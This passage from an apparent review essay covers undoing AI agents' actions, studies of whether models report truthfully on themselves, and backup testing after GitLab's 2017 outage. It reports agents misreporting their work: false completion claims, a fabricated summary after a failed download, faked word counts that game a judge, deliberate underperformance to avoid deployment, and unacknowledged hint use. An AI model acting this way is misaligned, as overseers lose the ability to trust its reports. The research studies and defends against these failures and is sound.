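In practice, the method did much better than its guarantee. Its estimates of whether Sokoban moves could be undone were highly accurate. In a task where walking on grass spoils it, an agent that rejected moves with a low estimate learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass. However, it learned more slowly, and the estimates came from earlier random runs, which must have spoiled some grass to show that it doesn't recover.

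*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility over a short, fixed window and for using one threshold everywhere, which users must retune for each environment. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that uses a learned classifier for a more modest purpose, to check whether it has entered an irreversible state so that it can call for a person. For an agent with access to a live database, the basic difficulty is getting training data, because a company can't let it make thousands of irreversible mistakes without harm, as a simulator can.

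### Rewinding the agent and rewinding the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its memory and the world. The memory is text, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, but the world can be restored only as far as the agent's actions allow. The paper sorts actions into four classes, which roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4. It argues that when an action can only be compensated for, no improvement in the model can remove the loss involved in reversing it, since even a better planner can't unsend an email. The remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation command, or to leave the irreversible steps until last.

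Zhai and colleagues tested a method that finds the earliest action that conflicts with a user's change of mind, compensates from there and replans. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it matched the quality of starting from scratch and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. The researchers assigned each tool's reversibility class in advance, so the result depends on those labels being right. For example, they class creating and deleting a file as an exactly reversible pair, which is true only until somebody else writes to the file.

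Rewinding only an agent's memory is dangerous. If the harness rewinds it to before the agent sent an invoice, the agent may send the invoice again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to restrict what a restored agent may retry. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes restoring the agent's context and environment together while keeping a separate memory of the abandoned attempts. Such features still seem uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

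STRATUS, a system from Chen and colleagues for repairing faults in cloud services, tries to reverse the actual changes made by failed repairs. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), each repair runs as a limited transaction with a saved starting point, and an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken. STRATUS then keeps or reverses the repair based on a measure of the fault's severity. A single severity score can miss other kinds of harm, such as when a repair ends the outage but deletes a customer's files. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, counts STRATUS as a rollback mechanism and notes that the evidence for this group of practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

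Before an agent acts, Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo the action. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other tool reverses or compensates for it. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of inverse steps. An exact inverse scores w, that person's confidence in the entry. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible one scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

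Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to book a flight, and the author is 95% confident that cancelling reverses the booking with a loss of 0.1. The score is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and the booking goes through. If the loss is 0.3, the score is about 0.67 and POLAR refuses the booking. A person can inspect the reason for the refusal, which is an advantage over a model's bare opinion. But POLAR never runs the inverse sequence, so Kang and colleagues rightly call it a hypothesis.

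Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the three domains of τ²-bench. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.29 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. On the retail tasks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21 for gpt-oss-120B. Perhaps weak agents propose so many wrong changes that blocking some of them helps, whatever the reason for the block. A comparison with a gate that blocked the same number of calls at random would show how much the search for an inverse contributes. Kang and colleagues also caution that the task score doesn't measure prevented harm.

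### Trying the undo

Waghmare and Sufi went further and ran the undo commands on small test files, databases and web pages. They made up the contents, usually in two versions per case, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

Git records a software project's history as a chain of commits, or saved versions. The usual way to undo a commit without losing work is a soft reset, which moves the project's current position back by one commit and leaves the project files alone. This restored everything the researchers measured after an ordinary commit, but not after a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps marker files that record which other line it is bringing in. The reset restored the position, the staged changes and the project files, but not the markers. If the user then commits again, Git creates an ordinary commit, and the history no longer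 shows that the two lines were joined.

The same command did worse after a colleague had added a commit. It moved the history back by one commit, which removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's mistake in place. A simple check that refused to reset unless the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this.

An agent might create a table in SQLite, a small database program, and later remove it. In a test, removing an ordinary table returned the database to its earlier state, but removing a table that numbers its rows automatically left an empty internal table behind. Most users wouldn't care, but the leftover table makes the removal a compensation instead of an exact restoration.

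In another case, a colleague added a row before the agent removed the table. The removal erased the row, and the database then matched its original state. A check that compared only the original and final states would have reported a successful undo. The check also has to verify that later work by other people is still there.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts SQLite's general write command in R4. The change becomes permanent before the tool replies, so the database's own rollback command has nothing to reverse. But when the harness had saved the old value, it could restore it with a conditional update, which took effect only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked, and it kept a colleague's later edits to other rows. If a colleague had changed the same row, the update did nothing.

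The experiment compared three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved copy to remove the agent's edit while keeping later ones.

| What a colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
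|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left as it is | File left as it is |

Each result held for all four test files. Restoring the whole file repeats the sushi agent's mistake of treating the starting state as the goal. The merge comes closer to the file that would exist if the agent had never changed it, but when two edits overlap, a person has to decide how to resolve them.

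Whether a half-written draft survives when the user closes the browser tab depends on how the page stores text and how the user tries to get it back.

| Draft | Open the address again | Restore the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Restore the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Empty | Complete | Empty |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | Complete | Complete | Complete |
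| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | First edit only | Complete | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The Safari tests used a different procedure from the others, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Closing and restarting the browser also lost the unsaved text in Chromium and Firefox. An agent that says "I closed the tab, you can reopen it" could be right or wrong on the same computer, depending on the page.

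### What tools declare about themselves

An agent rarely has such test results, but it may have the tool's own description. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software, which lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or reaching outside systems. Under the MCP specification, these hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

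Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes and compared them with the labels in their registry. They could compare 481 of the registry's 536 tools, and the hints and labels disagreed on 118 of these, or about 25%. The hints gave a more cautious class than the registry for 85 tools and a less cautious one for 33. Ten tools with a read-only hint were R4 in the registry. The hints cannot express compensation, so disagreement on all 13 tools in R2 was unavoidable.

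The registry itself may be wrong, so that 25% is not an error rate for the hints. Its labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. One of them, Sufi, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, but an AI system proposed 139 of those ratings and he approved them in batches. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were more cautious for 67 and less cautious for 6. The review covered all 31 R1 labels and kept only one, the worst result of any class. R1 lets an agent act first and tell people afterwards, so a wrong R1 label can do a lot of damage. An independent reviewer might be less strict, but until somebody checks, those labels are a weak basis for letting an agent act alone.

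### Two opposite errors

Before an action, a false "this can be undone" is usually the worse mistake, because it removes the reason to ask. If p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss if the action then turns out to be a mistake, and m is the chance of such a mistake, asking is worthwhile when

p × m × L > cost of asking

Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost $50,000 if it couldn't be undone, one deletion in 100 is a mistake, and asking a person for approval costs $5 of their time. If the AI claims that a deletion can be undone, asking for approval saves money on average when such claims are wrong more than 1% of the time, assuming the person would catch the mistake.

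False claims that an action cannot be undone also cause problems at this stage. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. It would have paused runs for approval 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. People who approve that many requests may stop reading them, and the requests would then no longer protect anyone.

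After the action, wrongly believing that the data can't be recovered becomes the worse mistake. Someone who believes this may never try to recover it, and Lemkin could have lost his database this way had he accepted the Replit agent's claim about rollback. They may also overwrite the recoverable copy while rebuilding. The opposite mistake costs them some time finding out that recovery is impossible.

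One successful recovery shows that an action can be undone, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because another method may work. For example, a soft reset didn't bring back the lost merge markers, but something else might.

### Testing a claim before and after acting

Suppose an agent is about to correct the delivery address on order 1182 and says that it can change it back. A reviewer can test this before the agent acts:

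1. Write the claim out in full, naming the account that would do the undoing, the deadline, and the records and messages it covers.
2. Save the old address somewhere the agent can't alter, and read the saved copy back.
3. Confirm that the account has permission to write to that record, without anyone else's help.
4. Rehearse on a copy of the database. Change the address, have a second user edit the order, run the undo, and check that the old address is back and the second user's edit is still there.
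5. Find out who receives the new address. If the courier prints labels every hour, the real deadline is the next printing, however long the company keeps its backups.

If the change turns out to be wrong, someone should save the current record before editing it, since the undo may also do damage. They then compare its address with the one the agent wrote. If the two match, the conditional update is safe to run. If they differ, someone has changed the address since, and a person should decide which one is right. Afterwards, someone other than the agent should run a query to confirm that the old address is back and any later edits to the order are intact. The courier's records will show whether a parcel has already left.

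When the agent says instead that the old address is gone for good, the reviewer should list the places where a copy might exist, such as the order's version history, the confirmation email, the courier's records and the hosting company's snapshots. Crane's data was recovered from a copy his host held, after the agent had called the deletion irreversible. The reviewer can test a backup by restoring it to a separate system and looking for the order there. If none of the listed places has a copy, the reviewer can conclude only that no known way of recovering the address works.

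## Experiments on how well models can report on themselves

Someone reviewing a refund might ask the agent whether it called the refund function, why it refunded the full price, and whether it is unsure about anything. The reviewer can answer the first question from the transcript, because the harness recorded the call. Similarly, the list of available tools was enough to refute o3's claim to have used a laptop.

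Asking why an agent did something means asking what caused the action. If the agent refunded the full price because the machine arrived broken, it would have acted differently had the machine worked. The transcript shows only what happened, so it can't confirm this. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but that is more text from the same model and may omit whatever changed the answer.

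Whether the agent is unsure is a fact about its internal state. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can save these numbers, but they have no labels, such as "unsure", to show what they represent.

Researchers get around both problems by creating the cause or the state themselves. They can add a hint to a question and compare the answers with and without it, or alter the model's activations in a known way.

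### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights (the numbers fixed in training) anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each of five written hints. For a given question, all five hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 read the model's reasoning and judged whether the model acknowledged relying on the hint.

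The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers after a hint, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of the professor hints and 35.5% of the hints about their own earlier answer. Some of the unacknowledged switches may have happened by chance, since Young ran each question only once without a hint and a model may waver between two options.

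These percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It gave 97.3% for the professor hints instead of 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds passes the word search, but a stricter judge may reject it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under one method and seventh under the other.

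For the same reason, Young's results don't show that models have improved. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed.

A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the admission, though a model that has to pick one option may just be answering briefly.

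The absence of a hint from a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's false claim of authority swayed the refund agent. If such an influence would appear in the reasoning 54% of the time, as with the professor hints, and would never appear there when the claim had no effect, then finding no mention of it lowers the chance only to about 32%.

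### When a model has to show its working

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can hide its use of a hint only if using it takes little work. For example, a model can copy an answer from a tag beside the question without mentioning the tag. If the hint is a calculation that leads to the answer, the model may have to work through it in its written reasoning, where a reader can see it.

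Emmons and colleagues had tested only Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the test on eleven models from six families, using questions that each model could answer at least half the time. They measured how often a model followed a hint without saying so, and subtracted how often it chose the same option without a hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but nearly always said so.

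This is encouraging for monitoring an agent for misbehaviour that requires complex reasoning. It helps less with simple shortcuts, such as copying a figure from the wrong customer's order, which requires no calculation. The experiment can't show why models ignored the complex hints. They may have been unable to work them out, or less willing to follow them after reasoning openly.

Models usually showed their working even on puzzles they could solve without it. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, in which case different training could remove it. Their tests of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training, give this some support. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but was also most likely to disclose this. It often worked out the right answer, noted the conflict with the hint and described itself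 giving in. After the next stage, it followed fewer hints, but when it did, it tended to argue for the hinted answer as if it were its own conclusion. Reinforcement learning then made it follow hints even less often, but no more likely to disclose when it did.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes ordinary reinforcement learning teaching a model a hidden shortcut. The model practised arithmetic with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so copying them would score about 75%. During training it followed wrong hints increasingly often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. An alternative training method made the model much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

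OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests for each new model.

### Injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's Claude models notice a change to their own activations. Lindsey found the pattern for a concept, such as capital letters, by recording the activations for a text in capitals and subtracting those for a comparison text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

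In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. The timing matters because a model that had already written several sentences about shouting could have inferred the injection from them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the right layer and strength. Other models did worse, and Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even the successful reports contained details that nobody could check, such as the comment that the thought was "overly intense".

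Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on agents that explain their own mistakes. Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activations, it said it had meant to write the word. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on those activations, and the model seems to have some access to them. But the answer was false, because Lindsey had supplied the word. An agent's claim that it intended an action may therefore reflect its earlier activations and still be wrong.

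A model's denial can also mislead. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reported only 0.3% of the injections. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Signals of the injection appeared inside the model even when it answered no, but they weakened in the final layers. The model remained poor at telling the nine concepts apart. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, compared with the roughly 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification if all nine were equally common.

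Researchers also disagree about what a correct answer demonstrates. The grading rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) require the model to say that it noticed an injected thought and to name the right concept or a close relative. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could detect injections by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that anyone had altered its activations. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but left the activations unaltered by any injection. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases.

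This result is compatible with models being able to detect injections, but it casts doubt on whether a correct detection shows awareness of the activations themselves. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment directly because the model is not accessible outside Anthropic, so it is unknown whether Claude would make the same mistake. Lindsey did find that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, which suggests they can separate the injection from the text to some extent.

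Singh and colleagues have a stronger case against an earlier design by Ji-An and colleagues. In that design, the model sees sentences with labels calculated from its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. The labels partly followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether someone had behaved unethically, so the model could predict them by reading the sentences, without access to its activations. When Singh and colleagues removed the link with meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The original success therefore isn't good evidence that the model has access to its activations. The drop doesn't prove that it lacks access, though, because an arbitrary label may also be harder to learn from a few examples.

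For someone checking an agent, the error rates matter more than whether the ability counts as introspection. Even if a model detected tampering 20% of the time when it occurred and never raised a false alarm, a 50% probability of tampering would fall only to 44% if the model reported none.

### Explaining a calculation

Researchers can also trace how a model's activations produce an answer, without altering them, and compare that process with the model's own account. In an invented example, tracing shows that a model adds 47 and 38 by two routes at once. One gives a rough sum in the eighties, and the other gives the last digit, 5. When asked for its method, the model says that it added 7 and 8, wrote down the 5 and carried the 1. The model's answer is correct and the method it describes is valid, but it did not use that method.

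Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate. This is probably because their training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1 and very little about how a particular model adds. People have a similar problem. Singh and colleagues cite 1977 research in which people made up explanations for their own behaviour.

Anthropic's system card includes a request from Mythos 5 that people verify its self-reports. This request is itself a self-report, and the model might produce it only because its training encouraged modest statements. It is therefore poor evidence that Mythos 5 can identify where its reports are wrong. The experiments on hints and injected concepts are a better reason to verify the model's self-reports.

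### Rewarding a model for confessing

Developers could try to train models to report on themselves more reliably. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, explains whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

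During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep its reward for passing and earn another by admitting that it cheated. OpenAI argues that ordinary rewards mix honesty with correctness, style and helpfulness, so a model can get a higher reward by hiding a failure, and that rewarding the confession separately removes this conflict.

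The judge of the confession can also make mistakes, so the model might try to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually easier than fooling the judge. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, a true confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely when the model can point to the line of code that tricks the tests.

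OpenAI tested this argument by training the answers and the confessions against the same weak judge. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, so the judge missed more and more of its failures. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

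The argument works best for faults that are easy to demonstrate. A judge can quickly check the statement "I faked the word counts", but checking "I followed every instruction" is as hard as checking the original work. A model that predicts the judge will miss a subtle fault could still gain by reporting no faults.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, defined as the chance that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. The wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, which would make it lower than the share of violations that the model didn't confess. If the model broke instructions in a hypothetical 30% of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 15% of its violations.

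Nearly all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Honesty training can't fix the second problem, because the same model, with the same beliefs, writes the confession. If an agent has written the same wrong refund limit into its code and its tests, it won't know there is an error to confess. The list of doubts might still help. Gemini CLI, for instance, could have reported that it never looked in the destination folder, even if it believed the files were there.

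Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to say so clearly and to count it as a failure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, to see whether it would fail on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

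The same weakness appeared when Barak and colleagues gave confessions to an automated monitor. Many of the tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, and the monitor often did worse with confessions than with the model's written reasoning. However, confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model's confession may be more accurate than an outsider's report because the model has access to its earlier activations. They propose comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's. If the two are equally accurate, a confession may be little more than a good transcript review. All these results come from OpenAI, which calls the work a proof of concept.

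### Looking for false reports in the activations

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look for signs of a false completion report in the model's activations, whereas a confession relies on the model's words. They call a run "completion-unfaithful" if the agent did not complete the task as required but its final report says or strongly implies that it did. This includes false claims of success and undisclosed substitutions, such as answering from a web search when the agent can't open the requested file. An agent that admits failure counts as faithful.

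Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 runs from three fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. There were 1,431 successes, 839 honest reports of failure and 940 unfaithful reports. The failures came from tasks the researchers had made impossible, for instance by breaking the file reader or asking for a document that didn't exist. In one run, Qwen3-14B was asked to download and summarise the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference. The download failed, but the agent wrote a summary anyway and reported the job complete.

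At each step, MCAIR saves the activations at the last token of the input. It combines those from the first step, the few steps before the report and the report itself, and a simple classifier called a probe turns them into a risk score between 0 and 1. The conference summary scored 0.9999. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best LLM judge. The only judges tested were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and a stronger one might close some of the gap.

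The choice of tasks also inflates the score. Every success came from a solvable task and every unfaithful run from an impossible one. A probe that recognised impossible tasks perfectly, but couldn't tell an honest report of failure from a false claim, would reach an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 on this mix of runs. MCAIR scored higher, so it must detect something about the report as well. If the test runs had the same mix as the whole collection, its AUROC on the impossible tasks alone must be at least about 0.75 to 0.83.

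The probe doesn't always work on new kinds of task. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, the AUROC on web research tasks was 0.498 for Qwen3-8B, which is no better than guessing. Adding four labelled web examples of each outcome under each prompt raised it to 0.842. Someone has to label those examples, as with Advani's text detector.

MCAIR can also intervene during a run. If the risk score goes above 0.5, the software tells the agent to check what evidence it has obtained and disclose any gaps. Xu and colleagues tested this on impossible tasks, with these shares of unfaithful runs:

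| Model | Instruction to the agent | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report limitations honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Report limitations honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The honest instruction alone, which requires no access to activations, produces much of the improvement for Qwen3-8B. Giving every agent the request to check its evidence, whatever its risk score, would show how much the probe adds. Because all the tasks were impossible, the experiment can't show how often MCAIR would lead an agent to withdraw a true claim of success.

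One case the probe missed resembles the errors that confessions miss. Qwen3-14B had to find the last ingredient of an alchemist's recipe in a presentation that contained only random filler. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe gave a risk of 0.0004. Perhaps the activations contained no sign of a problem because the model had not detected one, though a single case isn't enough to show that.

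MCAIR needs a new probe for each model and access to that model's activations. Anyone with the weights of an open model can build a probe. A company that uses Claude or GPT-6 Astra through the developer's interface can build one only if the developer supplies the activations. Otherwise the developer has to run the probe, and the company has to trust the score the developer reports.

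## What backup practice shows about proving recovery

Companies have relied for decades on self-reports from software much simpler than AI systems. When a backup program finishes its nightly run, it writes a line such as "backup completed successfully". This means only that the program reached the end without detecting an error, but the reader usually wants to know whether the company could get its data back if the original were lost.

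Suppose the company from the refund example backs up its shop database every night. The backup program may copy the orders but miss the refunds table, because a developer added that table after somebody wrote the list of what to copy. The backup file may be unreadable because the disk has damaged it or the only person with the decryption key has left. The last reported success may be three weeks old because the program has stopped running. The copy may be on the same disk as the original, where one accident could destroy both. Even a complete, readable, recent and separate copy is useless if the shop's current software can't open it.

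### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab.com is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a night when the company needed its backups. The database ran on a primary server, and a secondary server continuously copied its changes. Spam and a job deleting a user's account overloaded the primary, and the secondary fell too far behind to catch up. The engineers had to empty it and copy the whole database again.

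The copying tool hung without an explanation. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer tried to empty the secondary's data directory again, but ran the command on the primary. The engineer stopped it after a second or two. By then, only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first notice about the incident (GitLab, 2017).

GitLab had four methods for copying data:

| Method | Intended use | What the engineers found |
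|---|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon storage | Recovery | The storage was empty |
| Daily snapshot of the database disk, loaded into the staging environment | Testing changes on realistic data | One snapshot almost 24 hours old, and an extra one about 6 hours old |
| Daily snapshots of whole disks at Microsoft's Azure | Replacing failed disks | GitLab had not enabled them for the database servers |
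| Continuous copying to the secondary | Taking over from the primary | The engineers had already wiped the secondary |

The exports had failed because the database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but the export program was version 9.2 and stopped with an error. GitLab's software chose the version by looking for a database directory on the same machine. The export ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the software defaulted to 9.2.

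The scheduler did send emails about these errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The engineers would have received no warnings whether the exports worked or failed, so the silence had a likelihood ratio of 1. Any system that reports only failures has this weakness. A safer design sends a message after every success and raises an alarm when an expected message doesn't arrive. Regularly checking the storage would also have revealed the problem.

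GitLab says nobody tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. It had left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed its other backup methods were enough.

The engineers restored the service from the six-hour-old snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test. Copying the data back from the slow staging disks took about 18 hours. The staging process removes webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, so the engineers had to recover those separately. They also added 100,000 to the counters that number new records, to avoid reusing the number of a lost record.

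The site was fully back at about 18:00 UTC the next day, but GitLab lost the database changes made after 17:20 on 31 January. It estimates that this affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere, so the company could recreate the lost projects in a basic form, without their discussions.

### Recovery objectives

Two limits define an acceptable recovery. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest the service may stay down after a failure. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest period of recent data the company accepts losing. GitLab was down for about 18 hours and lost about six hours of data. With an RTO of four hours and an RPO of one hour, it would have missed both.

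The backup schedule puts a limit on the RPO a company can promise:

worst-case age of the data = time between backups + time a backup takes

Nightly backups can't guarantee an RPO of 24 hours, even when they all work. If a backup starts at 1:00 and takes two hours, a failure at 2:59 leaves the company with the previous night's copy, which is almost 26 hours old. If the previous night's backup had also failed, the newest copy would be almost 50 hours old.

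### A restore test, step by step

A restore test recovers data from a backup into a separate system and checks the result against a reference list made at the same time as the backup. For the shop, the list would contain the number of records in each table, the time of the newest order, the month's total refunds, and a checksum for each backup file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the contents do. A separate program should take the counts from the live database as it stood at the moment the backup captures, and save the list where neither the backup software nor an agent can alter it.

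The tester then works through these steps:

1. Choose a copy at random from all those the company says it has. An operator who chooses may pick one that is known to work.
2. Start the clock and restore the copy to an empty machine with no connection to live systems. Otherwise, the restored shop might email customers or issue old refunds again. Use only the instructions and keys that would be available if the original system were gone.
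3. Compare the checksums and record counts with the list.
4. Start the shop's software and run its own queries. For instance, open order 1182 and check that the month's refunds add up to the listed total.
5. Stop the clock when the software gives correct answers, and compare the time with the RTO. Then work out how old the newest available copy could be when a failure happens, and compare that with the RPO.
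6. Record the result, including any failure, and delete the restored customer data.

Each comparison catches different faults. A checksum reveals damage in storage, but it will still match if the program wrote the file incorrectly. Record counts catch the missing refunds table, and the queries can catch a copy that the current software can't read. At GitLab, the test of the daily exports would have failed at the first step because there were no copies to choose from.

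The test can still miss anything that isn't on the list. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) deliberately damaged test databases and then restored them. In MySQL and MariaDB, two common database systems, the restore brought back all the protected records but didn't remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created. The backup covered only the application's databases, and both systems keep accounts elsewhere. Counting orders wouldn't reveal the extra account, so the list should also include accounts and permissions.

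### Official requirements

Control CP-9 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, requires an organisation to back up its user data, system data and documentation as often as its recovery objectives demand, and to protect the copies. Control CP-10 requires the organisation to be able to recover the system to a known state within a time it sets itself. NIST's August 2025 update lists no changes to either control.

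The basic text of CP-9 doesn't require anybody to restore a copy. NIST puts testing and separation into additional requirements called enhancements:

| Enhancement | Requirement |
|---|---|
| CP-9(1) | Test that the storage is reliable and the information intact |
| CP-9(2) | Restore selected functions from a sample of the backups |
| CP-9(3) | Keep copies of critical software and security information in a separate facility or a fire-rated container |
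| CP-9(5) | Transfer backups to another site within a set time |
| CP-9(6) | Maintain a second system elsewhere that can take over without data loss |
| CP-9(7) | Require two people to approve and carry out the deletion of backups |
| CP-9(8) | Use cryptography to prevent disclosure or alteration |

Under CP-9(2), the sample size depends on how much assurance the organisation needs. A related NIST enhancement, CP-4(4), requires a full recovery as part of testing. Open Security Architecture, a website that catalogues the controls, lists CP-9(1) only for systems where a failure would have a moderate or high impact. It lists CP-10(4), the ability to restore components within a set time, only for high-impact systems. A low-impact system could therefore comply with CP-9 even if nobody had ever tested its backups.

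For CP-9(1), NIST suggests retrieving a random sample of files from the backup site and comparing them with the originals. This works for files that seldom change. A live shop database will differ from last night's copy because customers have placed orders, and if someone has damaged the original, a backup that matches it is damaged too. Comparing the retrieved files with the list made at backup time avoids both problems.

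The second system in CP-9(6) protects against a broken server, but it can also copy a mistake. A healthy secondary would probably have preserved GitLab's data, because the engineer deleted files on the primary's disk and replication would not have copied those deletions. If the engineer had deleted the tables with a database command, the secondary would have deleted them too.

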